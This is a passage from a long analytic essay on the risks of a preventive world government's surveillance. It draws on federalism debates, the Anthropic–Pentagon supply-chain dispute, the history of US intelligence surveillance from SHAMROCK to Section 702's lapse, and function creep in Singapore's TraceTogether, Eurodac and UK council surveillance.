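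People who cannot leave might still vote their rulers out, but Somin expects voters to know even less about governing the world than about governing their own country. He also asks readers to imagine a democratic world government with a 1 per cent chance of becoming a dictatorship each year. Its chance of becoming one within a century would be about 63 per cent, not the 37 per cent he gives, which is the chance of avoiding dictatorship for the whole century. The 1 per cent is only his assumption, and he guesses that the chance of full totalitarianism in the first century or two is far less than 50 per cent.

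Somin proposes cooperation between states instead, especially among a few major powers. He cites the Montreal Protocol of 1987, in which states agreed to cut the pollution that damages the ozone layer. Such cooperation works best when a few countries cause most of the harm and can ignore the rest. It would not stop an individual with an "easy nuke" in a country outside the agreement.

### Can a federation divide the power to watch?

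A federal world government would leave some power with its regions. Somin thinks this could reduce the danger, but he doubts that the division of power would last. Central governments in the United States, Canada and Australia have all gained power over time, and crises have made this easier. American politicians also tend to defend states' rights when it suits their party, which Somin calls "fair weather federalism".

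The political scientist Daniel Deudney is more hopeful about divided power. His *Bounding Power* (2007) sets out a republican security theory, in which people are in danger from violent neighbours under anarchy and from an unrestrained ruler under hierarchy. More destructive weapons make anarchy more dangerous over longer distances, so separate states have more reason to bind themselves together. Deudney argues that they can do this by restraining one another, without putting a single ruler over everyone. His historical model is the United States from its founding to the Civil War, when the states kept their own militias and the central government usually had only a small army.

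Under this model, the power of the states protected slavery for decades, and the system ended in a war that killed hundreds of thousands of people. Regional power can protect a local tyranny as well as a threatened minority. But the model did make it hard for the central government to rule the states by force.

Madison argued in *Federalist* No. 46 that if the federal government overreached, the states would write to one another and plan their resistance together. He estimated that the largest federal army the country could support would have 25,000 to 30,000 men, and that it would face nearly half a million militiamen led by officers of their own choosing.

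A central monitoring authority would undermine each part of this plan. It could watch the regional leaders make their plans, and it might hold embarrassing files on some of them. It would also have to stop regions from secretly making the most powerful weapons, because a regional arsenal could cause the catastrophe the authority was set up to prevent.

A world government could use surveillance to weaken regional checks without changing the powers its constitution gives the regions. As an invented example, suppose a world federation has ten regions, and any four of them can block an abuse by refusing to cooperate. If each region independently has a 30 per cent chance of refusing, the chance that at least four refuse is about 35 per cent. If the authority uses its surveillance files to halve each region's chance of refusing, the chance of blocking the abuse falls to about 5 per cent.

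Founders who wanted Deudney's restraints would therefore have to divide the monitoring as well as the armed forces. Regions could own the sensors, store the recordings and send the centre only the alarms. Inspectors from neighbouring regions could check that nobody was hiding a weapons project. The centre would then have no complete file on anyone, although regional governments could still abuse the recordings they held. This arrangement would be slower than a single system, so in an emergency that left only hours to act, the centre would have a strong argument for taking direct control of every feed. Afterwards, the regions would have to make it give that control back.

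### Staff who refuse or leak

Surveillance agencies have also had to rely on people who may refuse the work or reveal it to others. In 2006 Mark Klein, a former AT&T technician, disclosed documents about a room in San Francisco that received copies of internet traffic for the US National Security Agency (NSA). In 2013 Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, gave journalists many of the agency's secret files.

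Snowden's disclosures depended partly on national borders. He flew to Hong Kong before he met the journalists. When the British government pressed the *Guardian* to surrender or destroy its copies of the files, the editors destroyed the computers in London, but other copies were already abroad and the reporting continued from New York. Under a world government, leakers and editors could not count on a foreign country to protect them.

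Watching a whole population also used to require many people. In 1989 East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, employed about 91,000 full-time staff in a country of roughly 16 million. At the same ratio, an agency watching eight billion people would need about 45 million staff. An organisation of that size could hardly keep its purpose secret from its own staff.

Bostrom's Panopticon would need far fewer, because software does the first sorting. But even very accurate software could raise the two million false alarms a day estimated earlier. If each officer could review 50 a day, the authority would need around 40,000 officers on duty each day. Suppose that all of them could see that the authority was also tracking strike leaders, and that each had a 1 in 10,000 chance of exposing this in a given year. The chance that at least one would do so that year is about 98 per cent.

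Now suppose that an AI system reviews the alarms first and passes only one in a hundred to a person. The authority then needs only 400 officers, and the chance of exposure falls to about 4 per cent. A few engineers could change the AI system's instructions to track strike leaders, whereas managers who rely on human reviewers would have to instruct thousands of them or invent a convincing cover story. The remaining officers might not learn of the new targets, because the AI system could send those cases directly to another office.

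Developers could also train an AI reviewer to refuse improper searches. It would apply the rule to every case and would have no career to protect. But whoever controlled the reviewer could retrain or replace it, so the choice to refuse would rest mostly with the people who build and maintain it, and often with the company that supplies it.

### A supplier's refusal: Anthropic and the Pentagon

One such company, the AI developer Anthropic, came into dispute with the US government after refusing to allow the military some uses of its Claude models. The US Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, began using the models in military operations in 2024. In January 2026 it asked for "unrestricted use" for "all lawful purposes", according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. Anthropic would not authorise mass surveillance of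 Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. A Pentagon spokesman said that mass surveillance of Americans was illegal and that the department had no interest in it. The administration objected to a technology company limiting the military's authority.

On 3 March Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth determined that buying from Anthropic posed a "supply-chain risk" to national security. Anthropic's refusal prompted that decision, according to an order by the federal appeals court in Washington, reprinted in The Volokh Conspiracy (2026). The department cancelled its contracts with Anthropic, began removing Claude from its systems and barred other contractors from using Anthropic as a subcontractor. Anthropic presented evidence in its court filings that it might lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or billions of dollars, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v.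 United States Department of War*.

Anthropic sued in two courts because the government had issued two designations against it under different legal powers. In the summer, a federal judge in California ruled that one designation was unlawful retaliation for protected speech, according to EFF's *Judge Rules DoD Unlawfully Retaliated Against Anthropic* (2026). EFF, a digital rights group, had filed briefs supporting the company. On 25 September, the appeals court in Washington reached the opposite result on the other designation by two votes to one.

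The majority did not dispute the California findings or Anthropic's good intentions. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes its view that the legal test turns "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude, and the judges held that the department could reasonably fear the company would use them to block work the department considered authorised and necessary. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented on the ground that the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", as quoted in a news report reposted as Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

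On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling exposes US companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Varona, 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The government urged the court on 18 November to refuse, saying that the case raises no legal questions of broad significance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, with the request still pending, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably take the case, because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

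The dispute shows that a supplier can refuse publicly and force the government to defend its response in court, though it does not prove that the department planned mass surveillance or that Anthropic prevented it. Employees of OpenAI and Google, two of Anthropic's competitors, filed a brief supporting Anthropic in their personal capacities. A brief from two civil liberties groups, ACLU and CDT (2026), described the dangers of applying AI tools to the data that government agencies already collect.

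The September ruling also makes it riskier for suppliers to put limits in their products. A model that refuses some of its operator's requests is a small version of the foreclosure guarantee that Patell and Guest recommend. The court allowed the operator to count such refusals as a reason to exclude the supplier, and the operator can then look for another supplier that imposes no such limits.

Anthropic could afford to refuse partly because it had other customers. The ruling does not bar its products from the rest of the federal government, and it can still sell to private firms and abroad. A preventive world government that licensed AI developers could cut off all those sales at once, and a company that lost its licence would have no other country to move to.

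## What became of the legal limits on US intelligence surveillance?

In its dispute with Anthropic, the Pentagon pointed out that mass surveillance of Americans was already illegal. The United States has the best-documented record of how far such laws restrain a powerful agency. Since 1945 its intelligence services have repeatedly widened their surveillance in secret until burglars, reporters, leakers or members of Congress exposed it. Congress has then set limits, but the surveillance has later grown again, sometimes with Congress's approval.

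### What the Church Committee found

In August 1945 the US Army asked three telegraph companies to keep handing over international telegrams, as they had done under wartime censorship. The companies agreed. The NSA, founded in 1952, later took over the project, called SHAMROCK. At first its analysts wanted the coded messages of foreign governments, but by the early 1970s they were reviewing about 150,000 telegrams a month. The FBI, the CIA and other agencies also gave the NSA names to look for, and its watch lists came to include more than 1,000 Americans, many of them opponents of the Vietnam War. An internal history that the NSA declassified in 2013 names Martin Luther King, Muhammad Ali and Senator Frank Church among the people on those lists.

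In 1956 the FBI began COINTELPRO, a set of secret programmes to disrupt political groups. They first targeted the Communist Party, and later the Ku Klux Klan, Black organisations and the student left. Agents wrote anonymous letters to break up marriages, told employers about workers' politics and planted stories in newspapers. In 1964 the FBI sent Martin Luther King Jr. recordings from microphones in his hotel rooms, with a letter that he took as urging him to kill himself. In March 1971 antiwar activists broke into a small FBI office in Media, Pennsylvania, and mailed its files to newspapers and members of Congress. J. Edgar Hoover, the FBI's director, closed the programmes the next month.

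A Senate committee led by Frank Church investigated these and other abuses in 1975 and 1976, including the CIA's opening of mail and the political use of tax records. It counted 2,370 COINTELPRO operations that FBI headquarters had approved. The committee found that the executive branch had consistently spied on people without warrants because of their political views rather than genuine security concerns, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FISA Section 702 and the 2024 Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act* (2025), a background paper for members of Congress. For example, the FBI investigated the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, for Communist connections for more than 25 years, although a report in the first year had noted that the group tended to avoid Communist activities.

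Very few officials were punished for any of this. In 1980 a jury convicted two former FBI leaders, Mark Felt and Edward Miller, of approving illegal break-ins during a hunt for left-wing fugitives. The judge fined Felt $5,000 and Miller $3,500, and President Reagan pardoned both men the next year.

### A secret court

Congress responded in 1978 with the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA). Before wiretapping anyone in the United States for foreign intelligence, the government now generally had to show a judge probable cause that the target was a foreign power or its agent and was using the phone line or building to be monitored.

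The Act created the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court. The Chief Justice selects its eleven members, who are ordinary federal judges. A case begins with an application approved by the Attorney General. In it, an official swears to the facts and explains how the agency will limit its use of Americans' information. The court's own lawyers usually read a draft first and may warn the government that it is too weak. A single judge then decides, normally after hearing only the government. The target takes no part and usually never learns of the order. Since 2015 the judges have had a panel of outside experts who can argue for privacy in difficult cases.

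From 1979 to 2012 the court rejected only 11 of more than 33,900 applications, according to a *Wall Street Journal* count. Critics concluded that it was a rubber stamp, but the 11 rejections don't include applications that the government withdrew or rewrote. Reggie Walton, then the presiding judge, told Congress that the court's questions had led to substantive changes in 24.4 per cent of the matters it handled during three months of 2013. Judges also reject very few ordinary criminal wiretap requests, since police and prosecutors seldom file a request they expect to lose.

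Some of the court's refusals are public. In January 2025 it rejected an FBI request to use a classified technique because the government had not shown probable cause that a foreign power or its agent was using each place the FBI wanted to watch. The *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026) from ODNI, the office that oversees the US intelligence agencies, describes this refusal and counts 278 individual orders in 2025. Those orders covered an estimated 606 targets, 49 of them "US persons", a term that includes citizens, permanent residents and American companies.

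A high approval rate also does not show whether the applications were accurate. The court approved four applications to wiretap Carter Page, a former adviser to Donald Trump's 2016 campaign. In 2019 the Justice Department's inspector general found at least 17 significant errors or omissions in them. He then sampled 29 other applications. The FBI could not find the supporting files for four, and he found apparent errors or unsupported facts in the other 25. The judges had relied on the FBI's account because nobody in the courtroom had a reason to challenge it.

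### How every call record became "relevant"

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, President George W. Bush's administration considered FISA's procedures too slow and began intercepting communications without court orders when one party was abroad and it suspected either of them of links to terrorism. The *New York Times* revealed the programme in December 2005, after holding the story for about a year at the White House's request.

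The administration then went to the secret court, where a judge in January 2007 let the government decide for itself which targets had terrorist links. In May the court took that decision back and required separate approval for each target. Congress overrode this restriction in August with a temporary law, which it replaced with a longer-lasting one in July 2008. The 2008 law also protected phone companies from lawsuits over their earlier help. Exposure had brought the surveillance under a statute that still allowed most of what the administration wanted.

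The emergency programme also collected records of Americans' phone calls. In May 2006 the government moved this work under Section 215 of the Patriot Act, which let the FBI obtain business records if it had reasonable grounds to believe that they were "relevant" to an authorised investigation. Under the secret court's orders, large phone companies sent the NSA nearly all their call records every day, though an ordinary reader might have expected "relevant" to cover only the records of a suspect and perhaps his friends. The companies' records gave the numbers, times and lengths of calls, but not what anyone said.

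The government argued that terrorists use phones, that nobody can know in advance which records will reveal their contacts, and that software can find those contacts only by searching a complete collection. It concluded that the whole collection was relevant, even though almost every call in it was innocent. Bostrom's freedom tags depend on similar reasoning. The judge who signed the first order did not explain in writing why the law allowed the collection, and the court did not issue an opinion defending it until August 2013.

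The court limited what analysts could do with the records. They could start a search only from a phone number reasonably suspected of a terrorist link, then look at its contacts, those numbers' contacts, and the contacts of those in turn. If each number had 75 new contacts, a single search would bring in about 420,000 numbers. In January 2009 the government admitted that the NSA had also been checking new records daily against a list of 17,835 numbers, of which only 1,935 had met the standard for suspicion. Walton wrote that this part of the safeguards had "never functioned effectively".

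Most Americans did not know about this. *USA Today* had reported in May 2006 that the NSA was building a database of calls, but officials did not confirm it. Senator Ron Wyden knew how the government was interpreting the law but could not disclose it. He warned in 2011 that people would be stunned and angry when they found out. In June 2013 the *Guardian* published one of the court's orders, which Snowden had leaked.

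### What the call records were worth

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent federal agency that lost most of its members in 2025, studied the programme with access to classified files. In January 2014 it reported that it had found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the records had made a concrete difference to the outcome of a counterterrorism investigation. The programme had arguably helped to identify one unknown suspect in seven years, a San Diego taxi driver who had sent money to a Somali terrorist group. He was not planning an attack, and the board thought the FBI might have found him anyway. A three-to-two majority of the board concluded that Section 215 did not authorise the programme and recommended ending it.

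In May 2015 a federal appeals court in New York agreed that the programme was illegal. The judges said the government's idea of relevance had no clear limit, because it could cover any large collection of records that might one day prove useful. They did not decide whether the programme also violated the Constitution. The next month Congress passed the USA FREEDOM Act, which ended the NSA's bulk collection of phone records that November. The phone companies kept the records and had to search them when the surveillance court approved a specific number or other identifier.

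Even under the narrower system, the NSA obtained more than 534 million call records in 2017, including duplicates, from orders covering 40 targets. In 2018 it announced that it was deleting every record it had received under the new law because phone companies had sent some that it had no right to hold. It shut the system down in early 2019, and Section 215 expired in March 2020 when Congress failed to renew it. The oversight board later found that the system had cost about $100 million over four years and had twice produced information the FBI did not already have. One of those leads resulted in a significant investigation.

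### How Section 702 collects Americans' messages

The 2008 law contained another power, Section 702, which has proved much harder to end. It lets the agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad with the help of American phone and internet companies. Once a year the secret court reviews the kinds of intelligence the government wants and the rules for choosing targets, storing messages and searching them. The agencies then choose individual targets without the court's approval and give the companies the targets' phone numbers or email addresses.

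Only foreigners outside the United States can be targets, but they may communicate with Americans. If the NSA is monitoring an arms dealer in Karachi who emails his cousin in Chicago, it also collects the cousin's replies. The agencies call this incidental collection, and nobody has published a reliable count of the Americans it affects.

The number of Section 702 targets grew from about 89,000 in 2013 to 349,823 in 2025, according to ODNI's reports for those years. In 2024 Congress also allowed the agencies to use Section 702 against international drug trafficking. The secret court refused the first application to do so in February 2025 because the CIA's and NSA's rules did not protect Americans well enough, but it approved an amended version seven weeks later. Congress also required more businesses to help, including many with access to equipment that carries or stores messages. Goitein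 (2026), a lawyer at the Brennan Center for Justice who campaigns for tighter limits, told Congress that this covers "a dizzying range" of companies and organisations.

The court has found some of the collection itself unlawful. In 2011 Judge John Bates ruled that the NSA was obtaining tens of thousands of purely domestic messages a year because of the way it tapped internet cables. He noted that the government had admitted, for the third time in under three years, to substantially misrepresenting the scope of a major programme. The public learned of the ruling in 2013. The NSA also used to collect messages that merely mentioned a target's address. It stopped in 2017 after admitting that analysts had broken the rules for searching them, and Congress banned such collection in 2024, as the Congressional Research Service explains.

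### Searches for Americans

The FBI receives Section 702 data only on targets relevant to its open national security investigations, which were about 3 per cent of all targets in 2025. Its analysts can search that data for an American's name, phone number or email address without a warrant.

Defenders of these searches see no need for a warrant. CSIS's *Section 702*, a briefing from a Washington think tank, compares a search to an FBI agent's use of tax returns that the government already holds lawfully. But in February 2025, a federal trial court concluded in the case of Agron Hasbajrami that such searches could require a warrant. It was the first court to do so, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026), and the case went to appeal.

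The table shows how many search terms about Americans the FBI used. Each figure for searches covers the 12 months from December of the previous year through November, and the figures for targets cover calendar years.

| Year | FBI search terms about Americans | Section 702 targets |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2,964,643 | 232,432 |
| 2022 | 119,383 | 246,073 |
| 2023 | 57,094 | 268,590 |
| 2024 | 5,518 | 291,824 |
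| 2025 | 7,413 | 349,823 |

The figure for 2021 counts searches, so the FBI may have looked up fewer than three million people. One person may have several email addresses and phone numbers, and an investigation into attempts to hack critical infrastructure accounted for more than half of that year's searches. The FBI also overcounts when it runs searches in batches. If one term in a batch of 50 concerns an American, it counts all 50.

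Many of the searches broke the rules, which required a reasonable likelihood of finding foreign intelligence or, until 2024, evidence of a crime. FBI staff ran more than 278,000 improper searches between 2020 and early 2022, according to the encyclopedia article *FBI Section 702 query violations*. They searched for people at the racial justice protests of 2020 and the Capitol riot of January 2021, as well as journalists, crime victims and members of Congress. One analyst searched for more than 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign, and Justice Department reviewers found that only eight of the search terms had a strong enough link to foreign influence to comply. The secret court called the violations "persistent and widespread". The public learned of them in May and July 2023.

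A software change probably explains part of the fall in searches since 2021. FBI systems used to include Section 702 data in searches automatically, so staff searched it without meaning to. In mid-2021 the FBI changed the systems so that staff had to opt in. It later required more approvals and written reasons, and in 2024 Congress put many of these rules into law. Congress also banned most searches aimed solely at finding evidence of crime. The Justice Department must now audit every FBI search about an American within 180 days. ODNI attributes the lower recent counts largely to tighter controls and more careful staff.

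The official figures may leave out some searches. In March 2026 the secret court objected to filters that let analysts pull out Americans' messages without the approvals, written reasons or records that the law requires. It still approved another year of surveillance, according to *US Government Hiding Secret Court Ruling About How It Spies on Americans*, a repost of a *WIRED* report. The government had not published the ruling by December. FBI director Kash Patel told Congress that more than 99 per cent of the bureau's searches followed the rules. But that figure would not include an analyst's use of a filter if nobody logged it as a search, as Homeland Security News Wire's *Why Is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?* points out. The official count is therefore good evidence that ordinary logged searches fell sharply, but weaker evidence about all access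 to Americans' messages.

### The failed renewal of 2026

Section 702 has always had a sunset clause, a provision that ends a power on a set date unless lawmakers renew it. Congress renewed Section 702 in 2012, 2018 and 2024, and the next deadline was 20 April 2026. That month a Republican attempt to renew it for five years failed, and Congress extended the deadline by ten days, as Broadband Breakfast's *Congress Extends Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act Deadline* (2026) reported.

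On 29 April the House voted 235 to 191 to renew the power until April 2029. Its bill would have added penalties for knowingly breaking the search rules but would not have required a warrant. The next day both chambers agreed instead to extend the power again, until 12 June. As part of a deal with Wyden, the leaders of the Senate Intelligence Committee asked the government to publish the secret court's March ruling within 15 days, but the government did not do so.

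Trump then chose Bill Pulte, a housing official and political ally, as acting head of the intelligence agencies. Pulte had used his housing post to promote mortgage fraud investigations of people Trump regarded as enemies. Most Democrats refused to extend the surveillance power while his appointment stood. On 5 June the Senate voted 52 to 47 against taking up the House's three-year renewal, according to Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?*. The House rejected one more short extension 218 to 198, with 19 Republicans joining nearly all the Democrats, as the Associated Press' *A key US government surveillance program is set to expire* (2026) reported.

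Section 702 was no longer law after 12 June, but surveillance under it continued. The 2008 law keeps existing court orders in force until they expire, and the secret court had approved another year of surveillance in March. Companies still have to comply or risk a fine of $250,000 a day, according to KIOS's *A key U.S. spy tool has lapsed* (2026). In November Jay Clayton, the new intelligence director, testified that the lapse had caused no substantial decline in collection.

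The court's approval runs until 17 March 2027. *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026) reported on 20 November that leading Democrats on the intelligence committees wanted to renew the power before the newly elected Congress took office, while Wyden and other critics were holding out for major reforms. Supporters considered attaching a renewal to the annual defence bill. More than two dozen civil liberties groups objected that this would deny members a separate vote on warrants.

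If Congress does nothing, the government will generally need an individual court order for each target after March, but it may look for another route. In June two senior Republican senators urged the administration to prepare an executive order "if necessary" to fill the gap, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702’s Repeal* (2026). Ending a statute through a sunset clause does not remove the equipment, the stored messages or a president's claim to have powers of his own.

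### The four routes and the delay before exposure

The main episodes involved all four routes of mission creep. The dates below show how long each secret practice ran before the public had solid evidence of it.

| Episode | Main route | Began | Became public | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAMROCK and the watch lists | Breach and outside use | 1945 | 1975 | 30 years |
| COINTELPRO | Growth under the same purpose, then breach | 1956 | 1971 | 15 years |
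| Wiretapping without court orders | Breach | 2001 | 2005 | 4 years |
| Bulk call records | Growth under the same purpose | 2001 | 2013 | 12 years |
| Improper checks of call records | Breach | 2006 | 2013 | 7 years |
| Domestic messages under Section 702 | Breach | 2008 | 2013 | 5 years |
| Improper FBI searches | Breach | 2020 | 2023 | 3 years |

Some of these labels are debatable. The Bush administration claimed that the president's constitutional powers allowed wiretapping without court orders, so its lawyers did not see a breach. The secret court approved the call-records programme for seven of its twelve years, but an appeals court later found it illegal. The programme's stated purpose remained counterterrorism. Officials expanded it by interpreting one word broadly, so a rule limiting them to terrorism cases would not have stopped them.

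Unlike the unauthorised expansions, the 2008 law and the 2024 additions were public from the start, although some of the reasons for them were classified. Congress debated and voted on both in public, and the publicity did not prevent either expansion.

### Failed limits or slow correction?

People who think the limits failed can point out that the NSA's reach is much greater than it was in 1978, and that Congress has often responded to an exposed programme by legalising it. Burglars exposed COINTELPRO and leakers exposed the call-records programme, and both groups broke the law to do it. The penalties for officials were also light. In the earlier model of restraint, a fine of a few thousand dollars followed by a pardon would add almost nothing to the expected loss from misuse.

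Others can reply that the corrections changed what the agencies did. The FBI closed COINTELPRO, and no later FBI programme of comparable scale against political groups has come to light. The NSA no longer keeps a database of nearly every American's calls. The FBI's recorded searches about Americans fell by more than 99 per cent between 2021 and 2025. Justice Department reviewers found many of the improper searches without a leaker. In 2026 Congress let a major surveillance law expire because enough members distrusted the people in charge, although intelligence officials called the law vital.

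The delays also seem to have become shorter, from 30 years for SHAMROCK to about three for the FBI's improper searches, but this is partly because recent abuses can appear in the table only if someone exposed them quickly. If an abuse began in 2015 and takes 15 years to come out, it can't be added until 2030.

For breaches of the rules, the evidence fits slow correction better than complete failure. Judges and lawmakers often stopped a practice once people could identify the rule it broke, but they did much less to stop lawful surveillance from growing. Correction also didn't undo the harm to people the agencies had already targeted, such as King, who died in 1968, three years before the burglary in Media.

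A preventive world government with the same record might therefore break its rules for three to thirty years before anyone stopped it. When Americans learned of the abuses, they could still vote, sue and publish, and Congress could still revoke a power. But a world government could have spent those years watching the people who might stop it.

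## Do databases and emergency tools stay within their first purpose?

The US intelligence agencies worked largely in secret, and spying was their job. Much of what a preventive world government collected would be more routine, such as a register of DNA orders or a list of licensed laboratories. Governments already run many databases like these, usually openly and under laws that say what the data is for. They also give investigators special powers for stated purposes, but officials often find new uses for both the data and the powers.

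### When a new use counts as creep

Most new uses of old data cause little concern. A hospital that studies past appointments to plan staffing goes beyond the purpose for which patients gave their details, but few patients would mind. Koops points out that "function creep" is a pejorative term and writers who use it seldom explain what has gone wrong. In *The concept of function creep*, he tries to distinguish function creep from ordinary innovation.

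Koops defines creep as an "imperceptibly transformative" change in what a data system properly does. The system must start doing a different kind of thing, and the people responsible must fail to acknowledge this, so that the debate it calls for never takes place. Suppose the hospital lets the immigration police search its appointments. On paper, the police are just one more authorised user alongside doctors, auditors and insurers, but patients who came for treatment are now helping the police to find them. Koops argues that people who call such a change "creep" are pointing out that it is bigger than it looked, and demanding that it be discussed.

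If a parliament debated the change openly for months and then voted for it, that would meet Koops's objection, and his definition might no longer apply. But the change would still be an authorised expansion, and it would break the promise to the patients because the police would have the addresses.

An essay from the AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, argues that scholars are wrong to treat function creep as an exception, because the ability to take on new functions is a core feature of algorithmic systems. The essay concludes that people should expect these systems to be repurposed. If that is right, the founders of a database should consider from the start who else will want to use it.

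### Singapore's contact-tracing records

Singapore launched TraceTogether in March 2020 to trace people exposed to covid-19. Phones with the app, and later small tokens, exchanged coded Bluetooth signals with others nearby and kept a log for 25 days. People who tested positive gave their logs to the health ministry, which used them to identify contacts. The privacy policy promised that officials would use the data "solely for the purpose of contact tracing", according to MIT Technology Review's *Singapore’s police now have access to contact tracing data* (2021).

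Vivian Balakrishnan, the minister in charge, repeated the promise in June. Asia Law Network's *Why is everyone suddenly buzzing about TraceTogether?* suggests this may have encouraged people to join. Take-up passed the government's 70 per cent target in late December, around the time participation became mandatory.

On 4 January 2021 a member of Parliament asked whether the police could use TraceTogether records. Desmond Tan, a minister of state for home affairs, replied in his *Oral Reply to Parliamentary Question on Whether TraceTogether Data will be Used* (2021) that the Criminal Procedure Code let the police obtain any data for a criminal investigation. The police had already used TraceTogether data in a murder case. CSIS's *Singapore’s Updated TraceTogether Privacy Policy Could Erode Public Trust* notes that the same power covered the national check-in system and BluePass, a tracing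 device for migrant workers.

The police had this power before the app existed, and a privacy policy could not remove it. Balakrishnan told Parliament that he had forgotten about the Code when he gave his assurance. He had learned of the mistake in late October, when a member of the public asked him about it, but the government did not correct the record until Tan's answer in January. The opposition Workers' Party (2021) noted in a speech that several ministers had given the same blanket assurance since at least mid-2020.

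People who used the app saw this as outside use, because the police obtained health records for their own investigations. But existing law already allowed the police to do this without a new vote by lawmakers, so the government's promise was false when it was made.

Within days, the government admitted its error and promised a law, according to the Ministry of Digital Development and Information's *Upcoming Legislative Provisions For Usage Of Data From Digital Contact Tracing Solutions* (2021). The law, which Parliament passed on 2 February, limited police use of the data to seven categories of serious crime, including terrorism, kidnapping and serious sexual offences, and set a penalty of up to two years in prison for misuse. Balakrishnan took "full responsibility" but said it would be "unconscionable" to inhibit police work, according to TODAY's *TraceTogether data use* (2021). The law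 protected people more than the Code had, but still fell short of what the government had promised.

Singapore shut the system down in early 2023 and deleted the identifiable records from its servers, though the police kept those from the murder case. The tool did not last beyond the emergency, but many of the powers that the United States adopted after 2001 did.

Western Australia had a similar problem with its own check-in app. The state government had told residents that only contact tracers would use the data, but the police obtained it for two investigations under their ordinary powers. In June 2021 the state parliament banned any further police use. Australia's federal parliament had avoided this problem in May 2020 by making it a crime to use data from the national app, COVIDSafe, for almost anything except contact tracing, whatever other laws allowed. The inspector-general who oversees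 Australia's intelligence agencies found that they had incidentally collected some of the app's data, but found no evidence that they had decrypted or used it. Many other countries used a design by Apple and Google that kept the contact logs on people's phones, so their governments had no central database of those logs to search.

### Eurodac

European Union rules usually make one member state responsible for each asylum claim, often the one where the person first arrived. Eurodac is a shared fingerprint database that helps officials work out which state that is. The EU created it by regulation in 2000 and began using it in 2003. It held the fingerprints of people aged 14 or over who had applied for asylum or been caught crossing the border irregularly, and the police had no right to search it.

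The European Commission proposed giving police access to asylum seekers' fingerprints in 2009, left the idea out of a new draft in 2010 and put it back in 2012. It argued that a fingerprint from a crime scene might belong to an asylum seeker who was in no police database. Peter Hustinx, then the EU's data protection supervisor, replied that the Commission had not shown enough need for the change, and that the data's existence did not justify using it. The proposal also treated people unequally, because no EU database held the fingerprints of all citizens. An asylum seeker who left a fingerprint at a crime scene would therefore be much easier to trace than a citizen who did the same.

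In 2013, the EU adopted rules that let national police forces and Europol, the EU's police agency, search Eurodac to investigate terrorism and other serious crimes. The rules, which took effect in 2015, required them to try other databases first and show reasonable grounds for believing that the search would help in a specific case.

A further regulation, adopted in May 2024 and due to apply from June 2026, widened the system again. It added facial images, names and copies of identity documents. It lowered the minimum age from 14 to 6, partly, according to its supporters, to help find missing children and victims of trafficking. It also raised the time officials can keep records of people who crossed the border irregularly from 18 months to five years. Its stated purposes include controlling irregular migration in general, so a tool for allocating asylum claims has become a register of a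 large part of the EU's irregular migrants.

Lawmakers debated each of these expansions in public and authorised them over the objections of privacy officials. Koops's idea of an imperceptible transformation fits the whole sequence better than any single step, because lawmakers never voted on whether to build the EU's 2024 system all at once. Purpose limitation could not prevent this, since lawmakers changed the purpose with each new regulation.

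The people in the database also could not vote, so they had no way to punish the lawmakers who changed the rules. Most voters had no fingerprints in the system. The conditions on police searches give the people in the database some protection, but a future regulation could relax those too. Naarttijärvi (2022), in *Function Creep, Altered Affordances, and Safeguard Rollbacks*, treats the removal of safeguards as a separate type of slippery slope. There has been no reversal so far, and the Commission's retreat in 2010 lasted only two years.

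### A council and a school place

In February 2008 council staff in Poole, a town on England's south coast, began secretly following Jenny Paton, her partner and their three children. The council suspected the parents had lied about their address to get a place at a popular school. For about three weeks its staff watched the family's home and recorded their car journeys.

The council relied on the Regulation of Investigatory Powers Act 2000. Ministers had presented the Act as a way to bring existing surveillance into line with human rights law, and public debate had mostly concerned terrorists and serious criminals. But the Act and its regulations let councils authorise covert surveillance to prevent or detect any crime, or to prevent disorder. Councils prosecute minor offences such as dumping rubbish, so they had many grounds for using the power. In *The Grim RIPA* (2010), the privacy group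 Big Brother Watch counted 8,575 operations by councils over two years, including some to find people who had let their dogs foul the pavement.

In 2010 the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears complaints about surveillance, ruled for the family. It found that the council had not acted for a purpose the Act allowed, that the surveillance was neither necessary nor proportionate, and that it had violated the family's right to privacy.

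The Poole operation was therefore a breach, but the dog owners probably had a weaker case. Letting a dog foul the pavement could be an offence, and the Act set no minimum level of seriousness, so a council could legally watch for dog fouling if it filled in the right forms and kept its methods proportionate. Many people who had accepted the Act as a defence against terrorism saw such operations as mission creep, though Parliament had given councils the legal power to carry them out.

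The correction changed the law's wording. From November 2012, councils needed a magistrate's approval for each operation. They could use directed surveillance, the kind used in Poole, only for offences with a maximum sentence of at least six months in prison or for the sale of alcohol or tobacco to children. In the years that followed, the surveillance commissioners, who inspected public bodies and published yearly counts, recorded far fewer operations by bodies other than the police.

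Parliament made these changes partly because voters could easily identify with the targets. Newspapers could put a mother of three on the front page, and almost any parent could imagine being in her place. Asylum seekers whose fingerprints are in Eurodac have rarely attracted the same sympathy.

### The census in wartime

Before the 1940 census, President Franklin Roosevelt proclaimed that nobody could be harmed by answering it. He said the census had nothing to do with taxes, military service, immigration control or the enforcement of any law. A 1929 statute already limited the Census Bureau to using the answers for statistics.

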